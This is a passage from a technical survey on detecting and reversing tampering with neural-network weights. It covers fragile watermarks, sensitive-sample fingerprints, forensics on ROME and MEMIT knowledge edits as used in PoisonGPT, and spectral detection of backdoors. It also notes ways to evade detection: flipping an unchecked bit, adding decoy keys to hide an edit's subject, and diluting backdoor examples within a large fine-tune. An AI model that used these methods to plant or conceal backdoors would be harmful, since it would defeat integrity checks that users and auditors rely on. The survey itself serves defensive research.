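| 12 | Adaptive bit, for correcting lost accuracy |
| 13–23 | Mutual check, which links the weight to its neighbour |
| 24–32 | Self-check, computed from the first 23 bits |

(Their text gives the mutual check eight bits, but the total of 32 and their error estimate both require eleven.)

For each layer of the network, the maker uses a secret key to shuffle the weights, then joins the two ends of the shuffled list to form a ring. Neighbours in the ring are usually far apart in the original matrix.

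To compute a weight's mutual check, the maker XORs its protected bits with those of the previous weight and with the key. XOR gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. If there were three protected bits instead of eleven, and they were 101 in the previous weight and 001 in this one, a key of 010 would give a mutual check of 110. The maker then treats the first 23 bits as one number, divides it by 512 and stores the remainder as the self-check.

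An examiner who has the key recomputes both checks. If somebody has overwritten a weight, its own checks will almost certainly fail. The next weight in the ring will also fail its mutual check, which depends on the damaged bits, but it will still pass its self-check. The examiner can therefore tell which of the two is damaged and recover the lost bits from the intact neighbour by computing 110 XOR 001 XOR 010, which gives 101 again.

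A randomly overwritten weight has a one in 512 chance of passing the nine-bit self-check and a one in 2,048 chance of passing the eleven-bit mutual check. Its chance of passing both is one in 1,048,576.

This estimate depends on a better self-check than the one described. In binary, the remainder after division by 512 is the number's last nine digits. Here those digits all belong to the mutual check, so the self-check wouldn't depend on the protected bits or the adaptive bit. An attacker could flip only the adaptive bit without being detected. Gao and colleagues allow for another hash function (a formula that condenses data into a short check value), and one that used all 23 bits would fix this.

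The scheme also costs accuracy. The first 12 bits of the weight 0.05 fix its value only to between 0.0469 and 0.0508, and the check bits determine where in that range it ends up. Gao and colleagues measured the effect on four image classifiers:

| Network | Layers | Original accuracy | After embedding | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 7 | 97.65% | 97.54% | 97.82% |
| AlexNet | 8 | 97.49% | 97.63% | 98.63% |
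| ResNet18 | 18 | 71.89% | 64.16% | 72.06% |
| ResNet50 | 50 | 73.93% | 58.27% | 74.01% |

The correction uses the adaptive bit. Setting this bit to 1 in the weight 0.05 shifts the weight's range up to 0.0508–0.0547. For a share of the weights in each layer, Gao and colleagues worked out whether a larger or smaller value would reduce the network's error, and set the bit accordingly. They kept a round of adjustments only if accuracy improved.

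The full recovery of ResNet50 may somewhat overstate how well the correction works. Gao and colleagues chose which adjustments to keep by their effect on the test pictures, and they seem to have measured the final accuracy on the same pictures. The original accuracy was also low compared with the 91.26% that Gao, Tang and colleagues (2024) report in *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* for the smaller ResNet18 on the same dataset, CIFAR-10. An undertrained network can gain from almost any further training, so the correction might work less well on a well-trained one.

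To test the repair, Gao and colleagues overwrote randomly chosen weights in the first layer with random values. The three larger networks recovered their accuracy when no more than about 20% of the weights had changed. This limit makes sense because each weight is backed up in the next weight of the ring, so when 20% of the weights are damaged at random, one damaged weight in five has also lost its backup. A scheme called *GHCW* tolerates damage to up to 70% of the weights.

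These tests included no planted behaviours, and random damage is a poor model of one. Simple arithmetic still suggests how the method would handle them. A ROME edit, like the one in PoisonGPT, changes nearly every entry of one weight matrix. If that matrix had 4,096 rows and columns, only about 16 of its 16.8 million weights would pass both checks by chance. The examiner would know which matrix to suspect, but the marks would not show the single direction in which it had changed. Repair would fail because nearly all the backups would be damaged. Lazarus rewrites only a few neurons, so most of the backups would survive, and the examiner could probably restore the protected bits.

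### Where weights differ from pixels

Image researchers often judge a watermark by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures how much the marked image's pixels differ on average from the original's. Gao and colleagues consider PSNR unsuitable for networks, because a weight's importance depends on its size, its position and how strongly the output responds to it. A large change to a weight that feeds a permanently inactive neuron has no effect on the output, while a much smaller change elsewhere may alter many answers.

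Errors also spread through a network, because a wrong weight affects the input to every later layer, whereas a wrong pixel affects only one point of a picture. Gao and colleagues attribute the steep losses in the two ResNets to this build-up. Depth may not be the only cause, since the networks also differ in design and LeNet had the easier task of reading handwritten digits. The number of replaced bits matters too. Zhao and colleagues' 12-bit scheme changes a weight by less than 0.05%, and it lowered ResNet50's accuracy by only 0.31 percentage points. Replacing 20 bits can change a weight by up to 12.5%.

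Large language models have less room for check bits. Developers commonly publish them in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. The eleven protected bits and the adaptive bit would leave only four. A four-bit check would miss one in 16 random changes and leave no space for a backup. A model quantized to four bits per weight has no spare bits for a check.

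A maker could instead spread one check over many weights. One bit from each of 64 weights would make a 64-bit check, which a random change would almost never pass. The examiner would learn only which group of 64 weights contains the change, but a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would still have 262,144 groups, which is enough for most investigations.

The secret key is a problem for models that anyone can download. Users need the key to check the marks, but anyone who has it can also alter the weights and then write correct marks. A digital signature avoids this, because the key that checks signatures can't create them.

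### Checking a network through its answers

The watermarks described so far require access to the weights. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) is designed for a customer who uploads an image classifier to a cloud service and afterwards can only send it pictures. The customer can't rely on the provider for a digest of the stored file, because a dishonest provider can report the digest of the original. Instead, the customer uses *sensitive samples*, slightly altered pictures for which even a small change to the weights is likely to change the answer. The customer records the original network's answers to these pictures and later compares them with the answers from the cloud.

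The published version, *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), explains how to make them. The customer doesn't know how an attacker will change the weights, so the method looks for a picture x whose output reacts strongly to any change. It measures this sensitivity as

S(x) = ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖²

where f is the network's output and W the weights. The formula adds up the squared rates at which the outputs change with each weight. For the simplest possible network, f = w·x, raising w by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01 if x is 1, but by a full 1 if x is 100. Starting from an ordinary picture, the method adjusts the pixels step by step to increase S, and stops before the picture looks noticeably different.

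One sample may not be enough, because a weight attached to an inactive neuron has no effect on the answer. He and colleagues therefore generated 500 samples and selected a few to activate as many neurons as possible, each time adding the sample that activated the most neurons not yet activated.

In one test, the attacker modified a face-recognition network to identify anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses as the actor A.J. Buckley. Testing with one sensitive sample missed the change in 5.93% of trials, with two in 0.22%, and with three in less than 0.01%. Matching the three-sample rate took 38 ordinary pictures. Compressing a network to a quarter of its original size was harder to detect. Testing with one sample missed it in 48.93% of trials, and with eight in 0.04%. There were no false alarms, because an unchanged network always gave the same answer to the same picture.

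Sensitive samples draw more on adversarial examples (pictures altered to fool a classifier) than on image forensics. Gao, Cheng and Yin count them among fragile watermarks, although they add nothing to the network. They detect changes but do not locate them. He et al. computed the sensitivity only for the last layer, because every attack they knew of changed that layer. ROME edits a middle layer, so samples made this way would not be tuned to its edits.

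Later researchers looked for pictures on which a classifier is almost undecided, since a slight alteration to the model can change its answer. Gao, Tang and colleagues made pairs of nearly identical pictures, with one on each side of the boundary between two answers. After they planted backdoors in three image classifiers, at least one answer changed in 92.6% to 99.6% of the pairs, while at most 3.2% of ordinary test pictures received a different answer.

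Such samples also react to harmless processing. A *semi-fragile* watermark is meant to tolerate it, as a semi-fragile mark in a photograph may tolerate JPEG compression. *Semi-Fragile Neural Network Watermarking Based on Adversarial Examples*, by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, introduced one for networks. It tolerates light pruning, which sets unimportant weights to zero, but detects changes such as a backdoor.

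Gao, Cheng and Yin explain that the method creates its test pictures with two goals. One is to move a picture towards the boundary between answers, where it becomes more sensitive. The other is to keep the network's response close to its response to a natural picture. The balance between these goals determines which changes count as tampering, and Gao, Cheng and Yin note that it is hard to set. The method also classifies changes by how they affect the answers to the test pictures, and a backdoor that barely affects ordinary inputs could change those answers less than pruning does. A later version hides digests of parts of the network in the test pictures to show roughly where a change was made, but the pictures can't hold much information.

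Hoque, Riya et al. (2026) found in *The Fingerprinting Paradox* that a dishonest provider can often recognise sensitive queries and answer them from a retained copy of the original model. He et al. had expected that a provider would be unable to tell their samples from ordinary pictures.

### Tests on language models

In 2024 Gao, Cheng and Yin wrote that work on fragile watermarks had dealt mainly with image classifiers. No one seems to have published a test of a fragile weight watermark on a large language model in 2025 or 2026. There is some demand for such watermarks, though. MPAI, a standards organisation, lists detecting or localizing changes to a network among the uses of watermarking.

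Existing weight watermarks for language models are designed to prove ownership. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes one, EmMark, that works on quantized weights, which suggests that low precision doesn't rule out watermarks altogether. EmMark chooses which weights to mark by their size and how active they are when the model runs, so that the mark does little damage. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) calls research on weight watermarks for these models limited, and also proposes a mark meant to survive changes.

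Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a fragile mark on two language models in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, but the mark is in the text that the models write. They combine it with a robust mark so that a reader can tell whether a model wrote a text and whether someone has edited it since. The method isn't designed to reveal changes to the weights.

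Sensitive inputs have transferred to language models more successfully. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts after which the two most likely next tokens are almost equally probable. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next token, to the minimum. The model then gives the same first token every time for most prompts, but alternates between the top two when they are nearly tied. A tiny change to the weights can make one of the two clearly more likely.

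Finding these prompts requires no access to the weights. Chauvin and colleagues send each random candidate three times and keep those that produce more than one answer. For most of the commercial services they tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. They tried the method on 131 online endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. In controlled tests, it detected small changes about as well as methods that need the model's output probabilities, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only text.

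The false-alarm guarantee for image classifiers doesn't carry over, because a provider can change the answers without changing the weights, for example by installing new chips or rewriting the standing instructions that precede a user's prompt. Chauvin and colleagues aim to detect all such changes, so an examiner looking for altered weights would have to rule out the other causes.

### Weights drawn as pictures

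Model X-Ray, from 2024, uses image classification instead of watermarking. It turns a model's weights into a picture and classifies the picture with an image network to check for malware hidden in the weights.

The low bits of a large network can easily hold such a file. ResNet50 has roughly 25 million weights, so the 12 bits per weight that Zhao and colleagues used would hold almost 40 megabytes. Their results indicate that filling those bits would hardly affect the network's accuracy. The hidden program does nothing while the network runs, and another program has to extract and start it.

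A backdoor needs no hidden file, because the network's own calculation produces the harmful answer. Rounding each weight from 32 bits to 16 would destroy anything stored in the last 16 bits, but it would probably leave a backdoor working. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a classifier that has learned to recognise hidden files to detect an edit by ROME or Lazarus. Such a classifier might well detect a fragile watermark, because that is also hidden data.

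A picture of weights also lacks the spatial order of a photograph, where neighbouring pixels usually show the same object. The order of the neurons in an MLP is arbitrary. Swapping two of them, together with their entries in both matrices, changes the picture but not the model's answers. The lack of spatial order may matter little for detecting hidden files, which can change the texture of the whole picture. But the seven neurons that Lazarus rewrites would appear as seven thin lines in each matrix, at positions that depend only on how the neurons are numbered.

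## Facts rewritten directly in the weights

A knowledge edit is the closest thing in a language model to a pasted region in a photograph. The editor writes new content into one part of the model and leaves the rest unchanged.

### How ROME and MEMIT write a fact

ROME, the method behind PoisonGPT, changes W, the second of the two matrices in one layer's MLP. It treats W as a memory that maps keys to values, an idea that *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) traces to work from 1972. The *key*, k, is the vector of neuron activations that enters W when the model processes the last token of a subject's name. Multiplying W by the key gives the *value*, Wk, which the MLP adds to the residual stream.

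To plant a new answer, the editor searches for a value v* that would make the model give that answer, adjusting a trial vector in small steps. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, write the resulting change to the matrix as

ΔW = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k), where r = v* − Wk

Here r is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value the matrix already gives. C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, usually a sample of Wikipedia. Its inverse steers the change away from directions that ordinary text uses heavily, which protects the model's other answers. The numerator is a column times a row, so it has rank one. The denominator is a scalar that makes ΔW times k exactly r.

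The two-by-two example near the beginning was an edit of this kind. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) leaves the input key (1, −1) unchanged. To make that key produce (3, −3) instead, r must be (2, −2). If ordinary keys are spread evenly over all directions, C cancels out, and the formula gives the column (2, −2) times the row (1, −1), divided by 2. The result is the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

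ROME writes one fact at a time, and only in one direction. Meng and colleagues point out that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

MEMIT, which Meng and several of the same colleagues introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), can write thousands of facts at once. Its formula has the same ingredients:

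ΔW = R Kᵀ(C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K are the keys of all the edited subjects, and those of R are the corresponding gaps. An edit of 100 facts generally has rank 100. MEMIT also spreads the change over several neighbouring layers, six of the 28 in GPT-J. It first computes what the residual stream should contain at the last of these layers. Then, starting from the lowest layer, it edits each MLP to contribute a roughly equal part of the required change, recalculating at every step because a change in one layer alters the input to the next.

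### Finding the edited matrix without a trusted copy

An examiner who has only the edited model must notice that one matrix looks unlike the others. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of editing in how similar a matrix's rows are to one another. A ROME update is a rank-one matrix, so its rows are all multiples of the same vector, and any two point in the same or opposite directions. In GPT2-XL and GPT-J, more than 80% of the update's rows point in the same direction, so adding it makes most rows of the edited matrix more similar. For one group of edits in GPT2-XL, the average similarity between pairs of rows rose more than 175-fold, and the edited matrices stood out clearly from the unedited matrices of every layer.

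The sign disappears in Llama 3, a more recent model with eight billion weights, because about half the rows of its updates point one way and half point the opposite way. When the split is 80 to 20, the update pushes 68% of the pairs of rows together and 32% apart, but when the split is even, the two effects cancel. An average that treated same and opposite directions alike might avoid the problem.

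Youssef and colleagues' other test did show a difference in Llama 3. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, one for each singular value, and a strong edit should show up in the largest pieces. They removed the largest piece, then the largest two, and so on up to 15. After each removal, they had the model continue 100 Wikipedia passages. GPT-J averaged 1.37 different continuations per passage with an unedited matrix and 2.46 with an edited one. Llama 3 averaged 1.36 and 1.84. To use this test on a single suspect model, an examiner would also need to know how often an unedited matrix reaches the higher figure.

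Some edits damage the model so badly that no special test is needed to detect them. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text. ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to an average of 44.5, and one edit raised it above 21 million. In the three-billion-weight Llama-3.2, perplexity rose only from 9.46 to 9.59, a difference few users would notice.

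### Recovering the planted answer and removing it

Once the examiner knows which matrix to suspect, they still need to find out what the edit does. Youssef and colleagues developed a method for this called EditScope. They feed the model five new tokens that have no meaning and train one layer until the model responds with the planted answer. During training they swap in 600 edited matrices, each with a different edit, and keep these matrices fixed. Because the input is always the same, the trained layer has to extract the answer from the matrix.

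They tested it on 300 further edits from the same 20 relations (kinds of fact, such as where something is located) and on 330 edits from 11 other relations. To remove an edit, they used the simpler method of deleting the largest rank-one pieces of the matrix. They tried that on 310 edits, ten from each of 31 relations. These are the results for ROME:

| Model | Names planted answer, familiar relations | Names planted answer, new relations | Original answer returns after removal | Planted answer remains after removal |
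|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 99.7% | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 96.5% | 91.2% | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 91.2% | 87.5% | 62.9% | 26.1% |

In their summary, Youssef and colleagues report accuracies of "up to 99%" for tracing edits and "up to 94%" for reversing them. Both figures come from GPT2-XL, the oldest and smallest of the four models. Tracing accuracy is the share of edits for which EditScope identified the planted answer, and reversal accuracy is the share for which the model again produced the same next token as before the edit. The edited matrix was known in advance in both experiments, so neither figure measures how often the method detects that a model has been edited.

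EditScope also recovers only part of the fact. Applied to PoisonGPT, it might produce "Gagarin" without mentioning the moon. Youssef and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict the relation from the edited matrix. It was right 92% to 99% of the time when choosing between two relations, but only 27% to 65% of the time when choosing among 30. They did not try to recover the subject.

The claim that tracing needs no original weights applies only to reading a suspect matrix. The 600 training matrices are all edits of the original, so an examiner who can make them already has the original and could subtract it from the suspect matrix. An examiner without the original might be able to make practice edits on the suspect model instead, on top of the unknown edit, but how well that works would need to be tested.

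Deleting pieces of the matrix has no such requirement, because it takes no training. It works best where the edit dominates the matrix. In GPT2-XL, the largest piece of the edited matrix was almost identical to ROME's update, with a similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20 and the edit was spread over several pieces, so more of them had to be deleted. The best number to delete ranged from 11 to 15 across the models. Youssef and colleagues chose it using the results for the same 310 edits, so an examiner who had to guess it would probably do slightly worse.

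The measure is strict enough to count a difference in wording as a failure. GPT2-XL was edited to say that David Beckham played "football" professionally, and after removal it called him a "footballer" where the original model had written "soccer player". Other failures were real, such as Qwen2.5 still attributing the BMW 5 Series to Nissan.

How well these methods work depends heavily on how the model was edited. For single facts edited with MEMIT, EditScope named the planted answer in 91% of cases in Qwen2.5 and 66% in Mistral-7B. It did so in less than 3% of cases with AlphaEdit, a later method that confines the change to directions ordinary text hardly uses. Removing AlphaEdit's changes from Llama 3 required deleting 2,162 of the matrix's 4,096 pieces and restored the original answer in 64% of cases. Youssef and colleagues attribute this to ROME making the planted answer far more prominent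 than necessary, which AlphaEdit doesn't do. The sign they rely on comes from making an edit stronger than it needs to be, and an attacker doesn't have to do that.

### Checking a single answer

An examiner who suspects a particular answer may want to know whether the model learned it in training or someone wrote it in later. Youssef and colleagues' *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) treats this as a classification problem. The classifier receives the model's final-layer vector at the end of the question and the probabilities of the 1,000 most likely next tokens. It was trained on only 63 edited facts and 63 unedited ones, then tested on questions worded differently from those the editor had used.

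Accuracy again depended on the method, as these F1 scores for GPT-J show. The scores are based on answers instead of pixels. ZsRE is a collection of questions and answers, and CounterFact is a collection of false statements made for testing edits. MEND and MALMEN use a second network, trained in advance, to predict how the weights should change.

| Editing method | ZsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
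| ROME | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| MEMIT | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| MEND | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| MALMEN | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| No edit (control) | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The classifier seems to detect mostly the edited model's exaggerated confidence. Holmov and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL gave the correct answers in their sample an average probability of 0.045 before editing, and gave the planted answers 0.87 after a ROME edit. MALMEN changes the probabilities much less, and its edits are harder to detect.

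An examiner will rarely know which facts an attacker edited in the suspect model. Youssef and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on edits they had made in GPT-J and GPT2-XL, and tested it on edits in versions of those models that other developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. It did about as well as before, with F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.95 for ROME, 0.71 to 0.79 for MEMIT and 0.70 to 0.76 for MALMEN. When they also trained on one of the two collections of facts, ZsRE and CounterFact, and tested on the other, ROME scores stayed above 0.82. MALMEN scores fell to 0.26 in one model and 0.07 in the other when the classifier was trained on ZsRE and tested on CounterFact.

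So a public base model can supply the training examples for its descendants, which is an advantage over EditScope. But the examiner still has to guess the editing method, because the training and test edits were always made with the same method.

False alarms are a bigger problem. The test sets contained equal numbers of edited and unedited facts. For ROME edits in GPT-J, the precision and recall imply that the classifier wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 8.7% of the unedited facts, depending on the collection. At those rates, an examiner who checked 1,000 answers, only one of them edited, would get between 14 and 87 false alarms. The classifier also did worse when edited and unedited facts had the same answer, as with the edited "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin" and the unedited "Marlene Dietrich was born in Berlin". This lowered the F1 score from 0.89 to 0.71 for MEMIT edits from ZsRE. The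 classifier is better suited to checking a few answers that already look wrong than to searching all the facts stored in a model.

### What a trusted copy adds

An examiner who can compute ΔW can see which matrix changed. Sun and colleagues show that the examiner can also use ΔW to identify the subject of the edit.

The method follows from the formula for ROME. Multiplying ΔW by C cancels the C⁻¹ and leaves r kᵀ divided by a number, so every row of the product is a multiple of the subject's key. The key therefore spans the product's *row space*, the set of all directions that can be built from its rows.

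A key is a list of thousands of numbers, so the examiner can't read a name from it and needs a list of candidates. The examiner puts each name into a stock sentence such as "The mother tongue of ... is" and uses the base model to compute its key. The candidate whose key lies closest to the recovered direction is the likely subject. The examiner doesn't need to know the sentence the editor used, because the key depends mostly on the name. In every sentence that Sun and colleagues tried with Llama 3, more than half of the model's attention went to the subject's own tokens.

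For MEMIT, the rank of ΔW gives the number of edited facts, and the rows of ΔW·C span their keys. Rounding adds faint noise to every entry, so in practice one would estimate the rank by counting the singular values well above the noise. Each candidate's score is the length of its key's projection onto the span of the edited keys, divided by the length of the key itself. If two edited subjects had the keys (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), a candidate with the key (3, 0, 4) would score 3/5, and one with the key (0, 0, 1) would score 0. A candidate with the key (3, 4, 0) would score 1 even though nobody edited it, but such coincidences are much less likely with thousands of dimensions than with three.

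Sun and colleagues tested the method on GPT-J, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, with about 2,000 candidate names. It identified the subject of every ROME edit, but it was tested on only five edits for each model and collection of facts. The evidence for MEMIT is more substantial. When 100 facts were edited at once, the method recovered between 94% and 99% of the subjects. Extending the list to ten million names lowered this by no more than three percentage points. Comparing only the two models' outputs recovered as few as 58% of the subjects of MEMIT edits.

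They then looked for the relation by comparing the two models' uncertainty. For an edited question, the base model may spread probability over many answers, while the edited model puts almost all of it on one. They ranked 1,000 sentence templates by the drop in uncertainty from the base model to the edited model, relative to the edited model's remaining uncertainty. With 100 MEMIT edits from CounterFact, the right template ranked first about half the time and in the top 20 in at least 94% of cases. On ZsRE, it ranked first in only 8% to 33% of cases.

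In one failure, the edit changed where the band Anaal Nathrakh was created, but the correct template ranked 17th, behind templates about headquarters and software development. The edit had apparently affected a range of questions about the band's location, so the ranking also reflects how imprecise the edit was.

The work is meant to warn about privacy. A developer who edits a model to remove somebody's phone number might show anyone with both versions where to look for it. Sun and colleagues also propose using the method in audits, to check that an update contains only the corrections its maker has announced.

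It has two weaknesses as an audit. First, it can find only subjects on the list of candidates. PoisonGPT's subject is a description, "the first man to land on the moon", which no list of names would include. Second, an attacker can add decoys. Sun and colleagues designed a defence that mixes the keys of unrelated subjects into the update without changing its effect on the edited subjects. For 100 MEMIT edits in Llama 3, the defence moved the true subjects' average rank from 51, about the best possible for 100 subjects, to 394, and the edits worked as well as before. Sun and colleagues also prove that nobody can tell from the singular vectors and values of ΔW alone whether it contains decoys.

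With the decoys in place, the examiner can't reliably tell what the edit changed, but subtracting the original weights still reveals a low-rank change in the same matrix, and the examiner can still put the old matrix back. The decoys hid the content of a single ROME edit only modestly, since with the strongest setting the true subject still ranked 17th on average among the CounterFact candidates. Ordinary fine-tuning after the edit might hide more, because it fills the weight difference with other changes.

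### Whether the changed place is where the fact is

The fourth premise is that the part an examiner finds is the part that carries the altered meaning. Meng and colleagues seemed to have good grounds for this premise, since they used *causal tracing* to choose where ROME edits. The researcher first adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which makes the correct answer much less likely. With the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.92 to 0.001. The researcher then copies the vectors of a few layers from a run without noise into the noisy run and measures how much of the probability returns. Layers that restore a lot of it carry information about the fact.

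*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits work best at the layers where causal tracing locates a fact, and found little evidence that they do. The study traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at nine different layers. Tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit. If edits worked best where tracing locates a fact, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit would be clearly positive. It was −0.13 at ROME's usual layer, the sixth, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised that by 0.1 percentage points.

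Part of the reason may be that editing worked well at almost every layer, which left little failure to explain. ROME achieved 99% of the possible improvement at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last. But they found much the same with other editing methods, and when they erased or strengthened facts instead of replacing them. They hypothesize that many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so.

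For an examiner, this means that the location of an edit is poor evidence of where the model stored the original fact. Causal tracing also can't narrow the search, because an attacker could edit almost any layer. The planted answer still clearly depends on the edit that produced it. The study compared the success of edits with the location of the old facts, so it doesn't show that the planted answer comes from outside the edited matrix.

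Holmov and colleagues examined that dependence more closely. They looked for a single set of positions in the edited matrix that would undo many different edits when the weights there were set to zero. They trained this *mask* on 3,000 ROME edits, rewarding it for making the original answer more probable than the planted one, for affecting few weights and for leaving the model's other behaviour alone. They then applied it to 1,700 edits it had not been trained on:

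| Model | Share of weights set to zero | ROME edits reversed | Same top answer as the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| Llama-3.2 (3B) | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |

Masks for MEMIT reversed between 70% and 78% of unseen edits. The summary's figure of "over 70%" is slightly too high for ROME in Qwen2.5. On ten relations not used in training, the ROME mask reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama-3.2.

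The edits concerned different subjects and answers, so a shared mask could work only if the edits had something in common. Holmov and colleagues trace this common feature to the model's attention. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution towards the planted answer was 35 times the usual size. Attention in later layers then carried this signal forward, while the later MLPs processed the original fact much as before. The mask removed the surge in attention. They conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact without erasing it, which would also explain why such edits often fail to carry over to related facts.

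An edited model apparently still contains the original answer, and applying the mask or deleting large pieces of the model can often recover it. By contrast, a splice in an ordinary image file replaces the original pixels, and nobody can recover them from that file unless its maker prepared it in advance.

The mask also distinguishes the weights that changed most from those the planted answer depends on. In GPT-2 XL, the size of the edit at the masked positions was only a tenth of its size over the whole matrix. Squaring that ratio gives a rough estimate that the mask removes about 1% of the edit. Most of what it sets to zero must therefore be original weights that the edit needs to work. A map of the largest changes would have missed most of these positions.

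It would still have been of some use, though, because Holmov and colleagues reversed more than 90% of the edits when they set the 30% of weights that had changed most to zero. So an edit can be disabled in more than one way, and neither set of weights can be singled out as its location. The fourth premise holds for the matrix as a whole but is doubtful for individual weights inside it.

Holmov and colleagues also kept the mask active while they ran ROME, and the success rate of new edits fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need the shared mechanism, and suggest using such a mask to protect a model from tampering. But more than a third of the edits still succeeded. The mask also covers only the layer that ROME edits by default, and Hase and colleagues found that editing nearly any other layer worked just as well.

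## Comparing a model's weights with those of its base

After a knowledge edit, the difference between the suspect model's weights and the base model's weights (ΔW) is zero everywhere except in the few matrices that the editor changed. Fine-tuning usually changes more matrices.

### Why a map of changed weights is rarely enough

How many weights change depends on the kind of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers, and nearly every weight changes a little. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and the trainer rewards the better ones. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) tested ten models and seven algorithms and found that far fewer weights changed after reinforcement learning, in some cases only 5%. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025)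 gives a range of about 5% to 30%.

Changing only 5% of the weights in an eight-billion-weight model alters 400 million of them, and an investigator can learn almost nothing about what the change does from a list of their positions. Ranking the weights by how much they changed helps less than one might expect, because a planted fact can depend on weights that barely changed, as Holmov and colleagues found.

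The alternative, as in the two-by-two example, is to look for directions. ΔW is a sum of rank-one pieces, with the strongest first,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each v is a direction in the input, the matching u is the direction that the change adds to the output, and the singular value σ is the strength of the piece.

There is reason to expect a backdoor to be among the strong directions. When a model trains on one token, the update to a matrix is a column (the correction to the output) times a row (the input at that token). *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) shows that training repeatedly on a single input therefore produces a change of rank one, however many steps it takes. A trigger that appears in hundreds of examples produces similar inputs each time and needs similar corrections, so its updates add up in a few directions, while updates from varied examples point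 in many directions and partly cancel.

### A direction hidden in noise

Suppose that ΔW is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, and that ordinary training has changed each weight by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.001. Someone has also added a rank-one change with a singular value of 0.05, spread evenly over the matrix. This edit moves each weight by only 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005, which is a twentieth of the standard deviation of the random changes. The largest random changes among the million weights will be around 0.005, a hundred times the edit's effect on any weight, so a map of changed weights would not show the edit.

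The singular values do show it. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, worked out what happens when someone adds a low-rank matrix to a large random one. For a square matrix with n rows and noise of standard deviation e, the noise alone has singular values up to about 2e√n. An added piece with singular value s appears at

s + ne²/s, provided that s is greater than e√n

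In the example, the noise extends up to 2 × 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.063. The edit appears just above that, at 0.05 + 0.001/0.05, or 0.070, so the examiner can find its direction but can't locate it in particular weights.

This works for the same reason that a large window helps with sensor noise in photographs. If the examiner knew the edit's input and output directions, they could add up all one million entries with the right signs and weightings. The edit would contribute 0.05 to that sum and the noise typically only 0.001. But the examiner doesn't know the directions and has to search all of them. Some direction in pure noise will reach 0.063 by chance, and the edit has to stand out above that.

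The examiner also recovers the direction only imperfectly. Its squared overlap with the true direction is 1 − ne²/s², which here is 0.6, so the two are about 39 degrees apart. If the edit's singular value were below e√n, or about 0.032, the edit would not show up in the largest singular value, which would stay at the edge of the noise, and the corresponding singular vectors would be almost unrelated to the edit.

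Real training changes are not independent noise, so the calculation is a guide to what is possible rather than a test to run on a suspect model. Fine-tuning on medical questions or for a friendlier tone also produces updates that reinforce one another. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) starts from the same threshold rule, in its version for symmetric matrices, and then studies the outliers that training itself creates. A singular value that stands out is evidence of a systematic change, but most systematic changes are legitimate.

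In practice, a backdoor could rank below dozens of legitimate directions. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) raises this concern about its own experiments, in which 20% to 50% of the training examples belonged to the backdoor. An attacker could hide a much smaller share of backdoor examples inside a large, useful fine-tune.

### Matrices that write and matrices that read

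A direction is more useful once the examiner knows what it means, which depends on the matrix it comes from. Petrowitsch and colleagues divide the matrices in each layer into *writers* and *readers*. The writers are the last matrix of the attention part and the last matrix of the MLP, and their output goes straight into the residual stream. All the others are readers, which take the residual stream as their input. In the attention part, the readers are the query and key matrices, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token, and the value matrix, which determines what it copies from those tokens.

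If m is the list of activations entering a writer, the suspect model adds an extra vector to the residual stream at that point:

ΔW m = σ₁(v₁·m)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·m)u₂ + …

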